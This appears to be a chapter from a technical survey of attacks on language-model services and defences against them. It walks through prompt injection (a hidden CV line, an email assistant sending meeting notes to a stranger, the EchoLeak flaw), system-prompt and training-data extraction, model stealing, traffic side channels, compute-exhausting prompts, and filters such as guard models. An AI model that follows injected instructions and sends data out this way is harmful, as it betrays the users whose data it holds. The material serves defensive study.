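Suppose a recruiter gives a model the text of an applicant's CV (xᵗ) and asks whether the applicant has three years' experience with a certain programming tool (sᵗ). An applicant without the experience adds a line telling the model to answer yes, perhaps in white letters that the recruiter can't see but that software still extracts. The model answers yes, and the recruiter has no reason to suspect that it was following the applicant's instruction.

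The simplest version of A places the injected task after the original data:

x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ

Other versions put something in between to suggest that the context has changed, that earlier instructions no longer apply, or that the model has already finished the first task. Liu and colleagues tested five versions on 10 models and seven tasks, and the fifth, which combined the other four, worked best. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of which version would work best now.

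The definition assumes a fairly weak attacker, who can change the data but not the instruction, and who does not need to know the exact instruction or which model will process the data. It also excludes plain lies. An applicant who falsely claims five years' experience may get the same "yes", but has not injected a task, because the model is still answering the recruiter's question.

Defining prompt injection as making a model perform an injected task instead of its target task is too narrow for agents, which can perform the injected task and still complete the target task. An agent's output may also be an action, and each tool result it receives gives an attacker another chance to supply data. Damianakis and Psounis use a broader definition that covers any response that meets the attacker's goal by breaking the application's rules or going against the user's intent.

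### From an email to a leak

Damianakis and Psounis give the example of an attacker who wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. Suppose a user asks such an assistant to summarise the day's messages, and one of them is from a stranger.

1. The model writes a tool call to fetch the messages. The mail software returns them, and they join the context.
2. The stranger's message contains some ordinary text and then a passage asking for the latest meeting notes to go to an address the stranger controls.
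3. The model writes a second tool call, a search for those notes. The software runs the search with the user's permissions and adds the notes to the context.
4. The model writes a third tool call, which emails the notes to the stranger.
5. The model writes the summary that the user asked for.

The notes have left the company, and the user has a good summary, so she may notice nothing unless she looks at her sent mail. None of the tool calls is suspicious by itself, because the assistant is supposed to search her files and send email. The third call is an attack because the request for it came from the stranger. The attack could have failed at the second step, if the model had treated the passage as part of the message to be summarised, or at the fourth, if the software had asked her to confirm the recipient.

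Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that allow this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The stranger could not instruct the assistant if it never processed messages from outsiders. If it had no way to send data out, it might still search for the notes, but the stranger would not receive them.

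Removing access to private data is hard because an assistant that can't search the user's files still has the rest of the day's messages in its context, and those may be just as confidential. The ways data can leak can also be hard to spot. A model with no email tool may still be able to write a link, and an attacker can have it put private data into the link's address. When the user clicks the link, the data goes to the attacker's server. If the address belongs to an image that the application loads automatically, the data is sent without a click.

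The three conditions apply to data theft, but an injection can do other damage when fewer of them are met. The attack in the applicant's CV required only that the recruiter trust the model's answer, not access to private data or a way to send data out of the company. Damianakis and Psounis report a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, that let an attacker run programs on the developer's machine with just an instruction in a source-code comment. Tools that delete files, make payments or publish text create similar risks even when the attacker learns nothing.

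### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It answers questions by searching the user's emails, files and chats and adding relevant passages to the model's context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. An outsider can therefore put text into the same context as company documents by sending the user an email.

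The security start-up Aim Security found a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it named EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that an attacker could send an innocent-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later retrieved the email, it would follow the instructions, collect sensitive material and hide where the instructions had come from. The user did not have to click anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could reach any data in Copilot's context, which could include emails, spreadsheets and chats.

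According to Damianakis and Psounis, the email got past Microsoft's injection classifier partly because it addressed its human recipient and presented its instructions as routine steps. This is another case where ordinary English is ambiguous, since legitimate business emails often contain routine instructions too.

Aim described EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The zero-click part may have been new, but the general method was already known, and Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks seen in a dozen products. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for the flaw. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 and did not count effects beyond the vulnerable component or any ability to alter data.

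There is no public evidence that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that customers were unaffected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company's disclosure also ruled out exploitation in the wild. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment on 14 June 2025. These statements are probably right, but they are not independent, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft was much better placed than anyone else to look for signs of an attack.

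The repair took about five months. Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May, and finished the patch that month, before Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair and attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the problem. Microsoft changed the service centrally, so customers had nothing to install. In its statement, Microsoft promised further layers of defence but did not describe the fix, so it is hard to judge whether it blocked only this route or a wider group of them.

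Gruss thought a lasting solution would require redesigning agents, because they process trusted and untrusted text together. Microsoft's later record, *CVE 2026 42824*, describes another command-injection flaw in the same product that could disclose information. Microsoft had already fixed that flaw too. The record does not specify whether the injected commands were prompts, so it is only weak evidence that the same problem returned.

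### How injections vary

Researchers have classified injections in many incompatible ways. PIAtlas, a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, classifies them only by construction, which is how the text is built to make the model comply. It distinguishes construction from three other dimensions that it does not classify. Delivery is how the text reaches the model, for instance in an email, a web page or a tool result, and whether a person can see it. The goal is what the attacker wants, such as stolen data or the system prompt. The search method is how the attacker found the wording, either by hand or automatically.

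They derived the classes of construction by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text could change, and they found six parts. The table shows each part applied to the request for meeting notes and gives the share of templates (attack texts without their specific request) that used it. The benchmark figures cover 4,663 templates from 13 collections. The competition figures cover a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several defences.

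| Part that changes | Example | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | A plain command, or an extra step in the user's task | 99% | 99% |
| The apparent source | Formatting that imitates a system message or tool result | 35% | 76% |
| Legibility | Encoding, translation or unusual wording | 5% | 69% |
| The reason to comply | A claim to be the user's manager, or an urgent deadline | 29% | 67% |
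| The situation | A claim that the assistant is in a game or simulation | 14% | 4% |
| The form of the response | A ban on asking the user to confirm | 8% | 12% |

Most attacks combine parts, and the median benchmark template used two. The difference between the last two columns suggests that people facing a live defence use disguise and false sources far more than benchmark authors do. A defence could therefore do well on a benchmark that omits many of the attacks it would face in use. But the competition figures count attempts, most of which failed, so a high share does not mean that a method worked.

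Publicly disclosed attacks look simpler. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 incidents from 2024 to 2026, and none needed more than three of the six parts. Only one used obfuscation in its main version. In many, the important trick was in the delivery, such as a comment hidden in a web page's code or an image address that carried data out. PIAtlas deliberately leaves out delivery, so it is more useful for checking which wordings a test covers than for explaining how a particular company lost its data.

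The paper's title calls the attack space unbounded, because no search could cover it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts only 50 tokens long is

100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

and real injections can be much longer. David C makes a related point when he warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another way to word the request.

The number alone exaggerates the difficulty, because almost all of those texts are gibberish. Damianakis and Psounis expect the successful ones to fall into a limited number of groups, each with its own construction, so a tester could explore them one by one. Their evidence is mixed. They used a language model to convert the benchmark templates into vectors and grouped similar vectors automatically. The groups' agreement with the PIAtlas labels scored 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Within a benchmark,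 templates built with the same techniques shared a group 98% of the time. Such templates from different benchmarks shared a group only 0.3% of the time, less often than random pairs, because each benchmark has its own style of wording. It is therefore unclear whether a detector that learns a construction from one collection of attacks would recognise it in another.

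## Queries that extract secrets or exhaust the service

Some attackers want information that the provider or operator keeps private, or want to use up the service's computing capacity. Neither goal requires the model to write anything harmful or take any action. Each of their queries may look harmless, and so may each query from a client who copies a model by training another on its answers.

### System prompts

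An airline's system prompt might contain its refund rules, the names of its internal tools and a list of subjects to avoid. A competitor could reuse the text, and an attacker who knows the tool names could write a more convincing injection. A user tries to extract the prompt by asking the model to repeat the text that came before the conversation, or by presenting the same request as a formatting or translation task.

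The model can reveal its system prompt because the prompt is part of the sequence it continues, and it routinely copies from that sequence for useful purposes, such as quoting a fare rule or repeating a customer's name. An instruction to keep the prompt secret competes with the user's request but does not make copying impossible. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, found that token probabilities separated extraction attempts from harmless requests almost as well in models without chat training as in models with it. This suggests that a model's response to such requests comes mostly from next-token prediction rather than chat training.

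An attacker can't easily tell a real system prompt from one the model has made up. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a known prompt and measuring how much of it comes back. One common score is

r = LCS(o, c) / |c|

where c is the secret text, |c| is its length, and LCS(o, c) is the length of the longest series of words that c and the output o share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Zhang and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or more as a leak. Suppose the secret is "Never offer refunds above 200 dollars without a supervisor", which has nine words. The answer "I can't offer refunds above 200 dollars" shares five of them in order, so it scores 0.56. "Anything over two hundred dollars has to go to a manager" scores only 0.22, although it gives away the same rule. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, therefore measure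 similarity of meaning as well as overlap.

Zhang and colleagues built a detector called LeakGauge, which adds a fixed sentence after the user's request, stating that the assistant will now give its system prompt. The model does not generate this sentence. The service only measures how likely the model would have been to do so, one token at a time:

ℓₜ = log P(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input and z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens of the added sentence. The method assumes that an extraction attempt changes these probabilities in a way that a question about baggage does not. A very small neural network turns them into a risk score. All of this happens during prefill, and the service can reuse the cached request to generate the answer, so only the added sentence requires extra computation.

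Zhang and colleagues checked whether LeakGauge detects unfamiliar attacks by training it on one public collection and testing it on another, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the served model. The table compares it with two classifiers that use only the request and with a probe on the model's activations.

| Detector | Attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|
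| PromptGuard 2, further trained | 85.4% | 5 ms |
| PIGuard, further trained | 87.2% | 1 ms |
| Activation probe | 94.7% | 71 ms |
| LeakGauge | 96.3% | 10 ms |

The speed comparison is unfair to the activation probe. Zhang and colleagues ran the probe on a second copy of the model because their serving software did not expose activations. A provider that builds the probe into its own software could avoid most of the added time.

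A false positive rate of 5% would be too high for blocking requests on a busy service, and some harmless requests are harder than average to classify. Zhang and colleagues wrote 550 requests that resemble extraction but concern only the user's own text, such as splitting a pasted email into paragraphs without changing its wording. LeakGauge flagged 5.6% of them on Llama and 22.2% on GLM-5.2, a much larger model. A differently worded sentence lowered the rate on GLM-5.2 to 9.6% but raised it on Llama to 8.9%, so an operator would have to test the wording on its own model. An attacker who optimised against a known sentence cut the share of successful leaks that LeakGauge caught from 78% to 8%. Adding a second sentence that the attacker had not targeted raised that share to 98%.

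LeakGauge scores one input at a time, so it can miss an extraction that, like a gradual jailbreak, is spread over several ordinary-looking messages. Nayan and colleagues designed AdvGuard to detect the sequence. A classifier first scores each query alone and blocks obvious attempts. AdvGuard then converts the remaining queries into vectors and links each one to the most similar earlier query in the session, provided the similarity exceeds a threshold set from 10,000 harmless queries. For each linked group C, it adds up the similarities w of the linked pairs:

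s_C = Σ wᵢⱼ

A small neural network then examines the pattern of links in groups with unusually high totals. This last check is necessary because ordinary users, such as someone editing a letter, also send many similar requests. In one collection of real conversations, the check reduced false positives from 6.7% to 3.2%.

To test AdvGuard, Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four published attacks into five sets of harmless queries, with one attack query for every nine harmless ones. AdvGuard caught 91–100% of the attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. In longer conversations, its first classifier alone caught only 69%, while the full system caught all of them. They also placed AdvGuard in front of four small open models and ran two automated attacks that adjusted their queries based on the responses. These attacks recovered the exact system prompt in 73–95% of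 cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. An output filter that removes prompt text from answers was less effective and still let a continuous copy of the prompt through in 9–33% of cases.

AdvGuard added 33 milliseconds to the average query and 99 to the slowest 1%. It handled only about 22 queries per second, compared with 35–39 for simpler classifiers. The group analysis starts after 30 related queries, so an attacker who succeeds within the first few only has to get past the first classifier. When AdvGuard raises a false alarm, it blocks the rest of a legitimate user's session. The tests used English prompts and no large commercial model, so its performance on a current assistant is uncertain.

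Neither detector makes it safe to put a password in a system prompt. OWASP advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. An airline that enforces its refund limit in the booking software loses little if a customer reads that limit in the system prompt.

### Memorised training data

Models memorise some of their training text word for word, especially passages that appear many times. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that users could extract such text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word endlessly. After a while, the model stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, including people's contact details. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a large collection of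 web text, so they probably missed many others.

A plausible explanation is that endless repetition is unlike anything in the model's chat training, so the model reverts to continuing web text as it did before that training. Nasr and colleagues reported the attack to OpenAI before publishing. ChatGPT later began to reject requests for endless repetition, but the memorised text remained in the model.

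More recent measurements have focused on books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly 96%, but only after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. All four models date from 2025. A famous novel is close to the worst case because the web contains so many copies of it, so the results don't show that an attacker could extract a private letter that appeared once in the training data.

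A provider can compare each answer with an index of its training text and block long matches. GitHub offers a filter of this kind that compares its programming assistant's suggestions with public code. The minimum match length is hard to choose. Aerni and colleagues (2024) found that up to 15% of the text that popular chat models wrote in response to ordinary requests matched short snippets from the internet, so a filter for short matches would interrupt many harmless answers. A filter for long exact matches produces fewer false alarms but misses lightly altered copies. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation, but it has to be done before training, so it doesn't fix a model already in service.

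### The model's width and last layer

A client can also learn about the model itself. The last layer turns a vector of h numbers, called the hidden state, into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W g

where g is the hidden state, W is a table of weights and z is the list of scores, called logits. The number h is the model's hidden width, which often indicates how large the model is. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the score vectors can vary in only h independent directions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to measure the width of commercial models.

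A toy model with a width of 2 and four tokens might map a hidden state (g₁, g₂) to the token scores g₁, g₂, g₁ + g₂ and 2g₁ − g₂.

| Prompt | Hidden state, which the attacker can't see | Scores, which the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The scores for A and B are not multiples of each other, so the width must be at least 2. The scores for C equal those for B minus those for A, so C adds no new direction. Any further prompt would also give some combination of the scores for A and B. The number of independent vectors, called the rank, therefore stays at 2, the width, however many prompts the attacker sends.

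In a real model, small rounding errors make every vector look slightly independent, so Carlini and colleagues measured how much each direction contributed and looked for a sudden drop. Their estimate was 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 directions.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all the scores, but several returned log probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let clients raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. They used these features together to reconstruct the full list of scores a few tokens at a time. OpenAI confirmed the widths they found for five of its models. Two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovering the entire last layer of both cost less than $20.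 Measuring the width of one GPT-3.5 Turbo model cost about $200, and the team estimated that recovering its last layer would cost about $2,000.

Many different pairs of W and g produce the same scores, so the recovered layer is not an exact copy. The layer is also a small part of the model. In the open model LLaMA 7B, it has 4,096 × 32,000, or about 131 million, weights, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) uses the shape formed by the score vectors to detect a narrow layer beneath the last one. This reveals something about the model's design but is far from a copy of the model.

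After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The simplest change is to bar clients from using logit bias and log probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but developers use it to control a model's output. A provider can also add noise to the scores, which makes them less useful, or add dummy dimensions to the last layer so that the model appears wider than it is.

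### What encrypted traffic reveals

An observer on the same Wi-Fi network, or at an internet provider, sees only encrypted traffic, but the usual encryption hides the content of each piece of data and not its size:

size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + constant

If a service sends one token at a time, an observer can calculate each token's length and measure the interval between tokens. In 2024, researchers used token lengths to reconstruct parts of assistants' answers, and Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to its own service's answers.

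McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify the subject of a conversation instead of its wording. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces and tested them on held-out phrasings. They measured performance by AUPRC, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every conversation on the target subject above all the others. AUPRC exceeded 97% for 17 models and was lowest for Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71%.

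They also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target subject. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. Microsoft (2025), which employs both researchers, concluded that a government could reliably identify people who ask about a sensitive subject. That is stronger than the data support. For four models, the projected share of flags that are correct falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 harmless test conversations would produce that figure:

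0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,340) ≈ 10.5%

The projected 100% therefore probably means that a sample of about this size produced no false alarms, which can't rule out a rate of several per 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or themselves call for a conservative interpretation, but they also point out that an observer could strengthen the attack by collecting more training data or watching the same person over many conversations.

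Providers have three main countermeasures. Padding adds random text to each piece so that its size no longer shows the token's length. Batching sends several tokens together, which gives an attacker fewer and less detailed measurements. Packet injection mixes fake pieces with the real ones. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to these measures. The padding test used Microsoft's hosted version and the other two used OpenAI's.

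| Countermeasure | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested. But it isn't a complete solution, because Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent about 18 tokens at a time and the attack still scored 84% against it. Padding leaves the timing unchanged, and its random lengths partly average out over a long answer. Sending equal-sized pieces at a constant rate would hide much more, but it would waste bandwidth and slow the answer.

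McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some others declined or did not reply. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too small to matter in practice. That assessment is hard to check, because 92.9% is still a high score and the researchers projected false alarms only for traffic without padding.

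Shared caches leak information because a prompt whose opening is already cached gets a faster reply. According to McDonald and Bar Or, Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker on the same server can exploit this by sending guesses and timing the replies. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same opening. Some services also reuse results for prompts with a similar meaning, so guesses there don't have to be exact. Gu and colleagues (2025) tested commercial APIs for these timing differences and found caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI.

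Giving each user a separate cache prevents another user's prompt from speeding up the attacker's reply, but the service must then process the same text repeatedly. If 500 customers use an assistant with a 4,000-token system prompt, a shared cache lets the service process that prompt once, whereas per-user caches require it to do so 500 times, or 2 million tokens in total. A sensible compromise is to share the cache for the operator's fixed text among that operator's customers and keep a separate cache for what each customer writes. An attacker could then learn from the timing that someone had recently used the assistant, but not what they had asked.

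### Requests that consume too much

A model runs once for every token it generates, so a short request that triggers a very long response can use a lot of compute. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong and colleagues searched for inputs that make the end-of-sequence token unlikely. These inputs made open models' answers roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal. The search required the models' weights, so the attack is less of a threat to closed models.

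Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are easier to slow down. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, hid difficult but irrelevant puzzles in text that a model retrieved to answer a question. The model worked on the puzzles and then answered the original question correctly, so the user would notice only a delay. Responses took up to 18 times as long to generate on one set of questions and up to 46 times as long on another. The tested models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer systems have since replaced. The attack is a form of indirect injection, but the puzzles contain nothing harmful for a content filter to detect.

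The operator usually pays for the extra tokens. Suppose a normal answer uses 500 tokens at $10 per million, which costs half a cent. If an attacker makes the answer 46 times as long, it costs 23 cents, and 10,000 such requests a day cost $2,300 instead of $50.

Limiting the number of requests does not prevent this. A user allowed 60 requests a minute can generate 30,000 tokens a minute if each answer has 500 tokens, but 1.2 million if each has 20,000. Providers therefore need to limit tokens as well, including those in the reasoning that users don't see. A maximum response length limits the damage from one request, and a time limit stops requests that run unusually long. Both can cut off a legitimate user with a hard problem, who may have to pay for the unfinished work.

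A spending cap limits the operator's bill, but an attacker who uses up the budget takes the assistant offline for everyone. Separate caps for each customer keep one account from using up the others' share. They work less well on a public website, where a visitor without an account may get a new allowance by starting another session.

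## Filters that read the prompt and the response

The filters that need the least computation use statistics about the wording of a prompt, and those that need more use a second language model to judge the content of the prompt or the response.

### Perplexity

Optimised suffixes are usually gibberish, and a language model gives gibberish low probabilities. Perplexity turns those probabilities into one score. For a text of T tokens,

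PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If the mean log-probability is −3, the perplexity is e³, or about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. If the mean is −7, the perplexity is about 1,097.

A perplexity filter can miss a short suffix in a long ordinary prompt because it averages over all the tokens. If 80 ordinary tokens have an average log-probability of −3 and a 20-token suffix averages −7, the whole prompt averages −3.8, which gives a perplexity of only about 45. A chunk containing only the suffix would have a perplexity of 1,097. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores the prompt in chunks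 and flags it if any chunk's perplexity is too high. Both the whole-prompt and windowed filters caught every suffix that the optimiser produced and passed all the plain requests to which the suffixes had been added.

Those requests were in clean English, but much real text isn't. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" under GPT-2, a small, old model. Doubling the last letter raises it to 1,045. Code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). A strict filter could block much of a coding assistant's legitimate work.

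In the Gemini tests, the filter worked extremely well against unreadable attack strings but poorly against readable ones, such as a false claim to own a server written in ordinary English. An attacker can also search for suffixes that read more naturally. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that this defeated a filter that had perfectly separated prompts with the original suffixes from benign ones. Perplexity is still a reasonable extra check where prompts are mostly prose, because the model already computes the necessary probabilities and the check adds little computation.

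### Perturbing the prompt and voting

Optimised suffixes are also fragile, and a few changed characters often stop them from working. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built a defence on this. The service makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and gets a response to every copy. A judge then marks each response as 1 if it is a successful jailbreak and 0 if it is not. The vote is

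V = 1 if (1/N) × Σⱼ JB(Rⱼ) > ½, and otherwise 0

where Rⱼ is the response to copy j and JB is the judge's mark. The service returns one of the responses that agree with the majority.

Voting helps only if the changes usually break the attack. The table gives the chance that the service returns a safe response to each of two hypothetical attacks.

| Copies | Changes break the attack 80% of the time | Changes break the attack 30% of the time |
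|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% |
| 11 | 99% | 8% |

A fluent request resembles the second attack because people and models can understand a sentence with a few typos. Most responses to such an attack are harmful, so extra copies make a harmful final answer more likely.

Robey and colleagues tested the method mainly on suffixes. With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, the success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2, both open models from 2023. With eight or more copies, the success rate fell below 1%. Against PAIR, in which another model writes fluent jailbreaks, the method only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

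Ten copies of a prompt require ten model responses, and the service can't start streaming until it has counted the votes. Robey and colleagues argue that the defence still takes little computation compared with the roughly 256,000 queries GCG needs to find a suffix. But an attacker can run that search once and reuse the suffix, while the provider must process extra copies of every request, including harmless ones.

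The random changes also make the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. One variant restored performance on a test of instruction-following by answering the original prompt whenever the vote indicated no jailbreak. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random character changes with rewrites that keep the meaning. These rewrites could also disrupt an attack that depends on a particular fluent wording.

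SmoothLLM did much worse against a broader set of attacks on newer models. Hong and colleagues ran 16 attacks, none of them GCG, on six models available through APIs. SmoothLLM reduced the average success rate only from 26.5% to 22.8%. It was also the slowest defence they tested, at about 104 seconds per run. In 6.7% of cases, the response was safe without SmoothLLM but harmful with it.

### Guard models

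To detect fluent attacks, a filter has to judge what the text is about. The crudest way is a list of forbidden words. Hong and colleagues tested a filter that searched the model's answers for refusals and listed phrases, and replaced any answer it flagged with a fixed refusal. On six models, it cut the average attack success rate to 2.7%, lower than any of the other four defences they tested on those models. But accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions fell from 89.2% to 28.6%, too low for an assistant to be of much use.

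A guard model is a language model that receives a policy and a text and returns a label, such as "unsafe", with the category of harm. The text can be a prompt, a response or both. A guard model can often distinguish a question about killing a frozen program from one about killing a person, although both contain the word "kill".

Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is trained on a fixed list of harm categories. This suits a provider whose rules resemble that list. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, instead reads the provider's own policy and reasons about it before giving a label. An airline could write a policy that allows passengers to ask whether ammunition may go in checked baggage but forbids advice on getting it past security. If the rules changed, the airline could update the policy the same day. But the guard has to process the policy and generate its reasoning for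 each text it checks, which takes more computation than returning a short label.

A guard with fixed categories can stop many attacks that get past the served model. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) applied Llama Guard 3, a later version with 8 billion parameters, to the responses of 13 models under three kinds of suffix attack. Success rates fell from 54–77% to 6–18%. The guard didn't need to recognise the suffix, because a suffix that makes the served model comply usually leaves the harmful answer in plain language. These figures don't include false positives, so they don't show whether a provider could use the same threshold on all its traffic without blocking too many harmless responses.

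### Five lightweight defences compared

Small organisations often run small open models and can't afford to train a classifier. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, February 2026) compared five defences that such organisations could add without retraining their models. The study tried 74 attack prompts on each defence with each of six models, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters, for a total of 2,220 runs. Many of the prompts were long and combined role-play with other techniques.

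| Defence | How it works | Reported attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-examination | A second model, DeepSeek-R1, labels the answer safe or harmful | 0% on two models, about 9.5% on Llama 3.2 1B |
| Voting | The model writes several answers and the service picks one by majority verdict | About 13–15% on two of the smaller models |
| Hardened system prompt | Extra safety rules come before the user's message | Near 0% on two small models, about 39% on Llama 3.2 3B |
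| Similarity search | The service compares the prompt's vector with those of known attacks | About 25–30% on the larger models |
| Keyword filter | The service blocks known attack phrases | Over 30% on Gemma 3 1B, about 42% on Llama 3.2 3B |

Self-examination did best and the keyword filter did worst. That ranking is plausible because self-examination here is a guard model that reads the question and answer together, while a keyword filter misses any new wording.

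The percentages are less informative than the ranking. Jaiswal and colleagues used a different, easier set of prompts for the tests without a defence, so how much each defence reduced attack success is unknown. For example, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B gave harmful answers to 1 of 73 jailbreak prompts without a defence, but about 13–15% of attacks on it succeeded with voting. Harder prompts are a more likely explanation for the higher rate than harm from voting. For the same reason, this model's 0% under self-examination is weak evidence that the defence works. The other model with 0% was Qwen3 4B, which completed no answers in the earlier jailbreak test.

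The researchers also counted empty responses as safe and did not test the defences on harmless prompts, so a defence that blocked everything would have ranked first. Their results show at most that a second model reading the answer is a better starting point than a list of phrases for an organisation that can accept up to twice the response time.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

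A provider with more resources can train its own guard models for one kind of harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which they defined as strategies that reliably get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. An untrained person trying to make a weapon needs correct help with many steps and can't easily tell which answers are wrong, so one lucky answer is much less useful to them than a universal jailbreak.

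"Constitutional Classifiers" builds its filters from a constitution, a written list of harmful and harmless categories. For example, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining school chemistry. The harmless categories matter because a classifier trained without them may learn to treat any mention of chemistry as suspicious.

A model without refusal training then wrote questions in each category and answers to them. The team removed accidental refusals and varied the examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also had a model invent new attacks. They could therefore build a large labelled dataset without waiting for real attacks, and cover a new danger by changing the constitution and generating more data.

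They used the data to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the entire prompt and can block it before the served model answers. The output classifier reads only the response and estimates, after each token, whether the complete response will be harmful. Its training loss is

L = λ × L_NTP + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)

Here y is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the estimated probability of harm after k tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₖ for a harmful response and −log(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one. If the response is harmful, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The term L_NTP, weighted by λ, trains the classifier on ordinary next-token prediction. It acts as a regulariser, which makes the classifier less likely to fit its training examples too closely.

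The service stops the response as soon as pₖ exceeds the threshold. This allows streaming, but a brief error can block a response. With a threshold of 0.6, estimates of 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.15 would block the response at the third token, even though the fourth is low again. The highest estimate so far determines the outcome, so the team gradually shifted training from the separate estimates to their running maximum. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token then affects the update.

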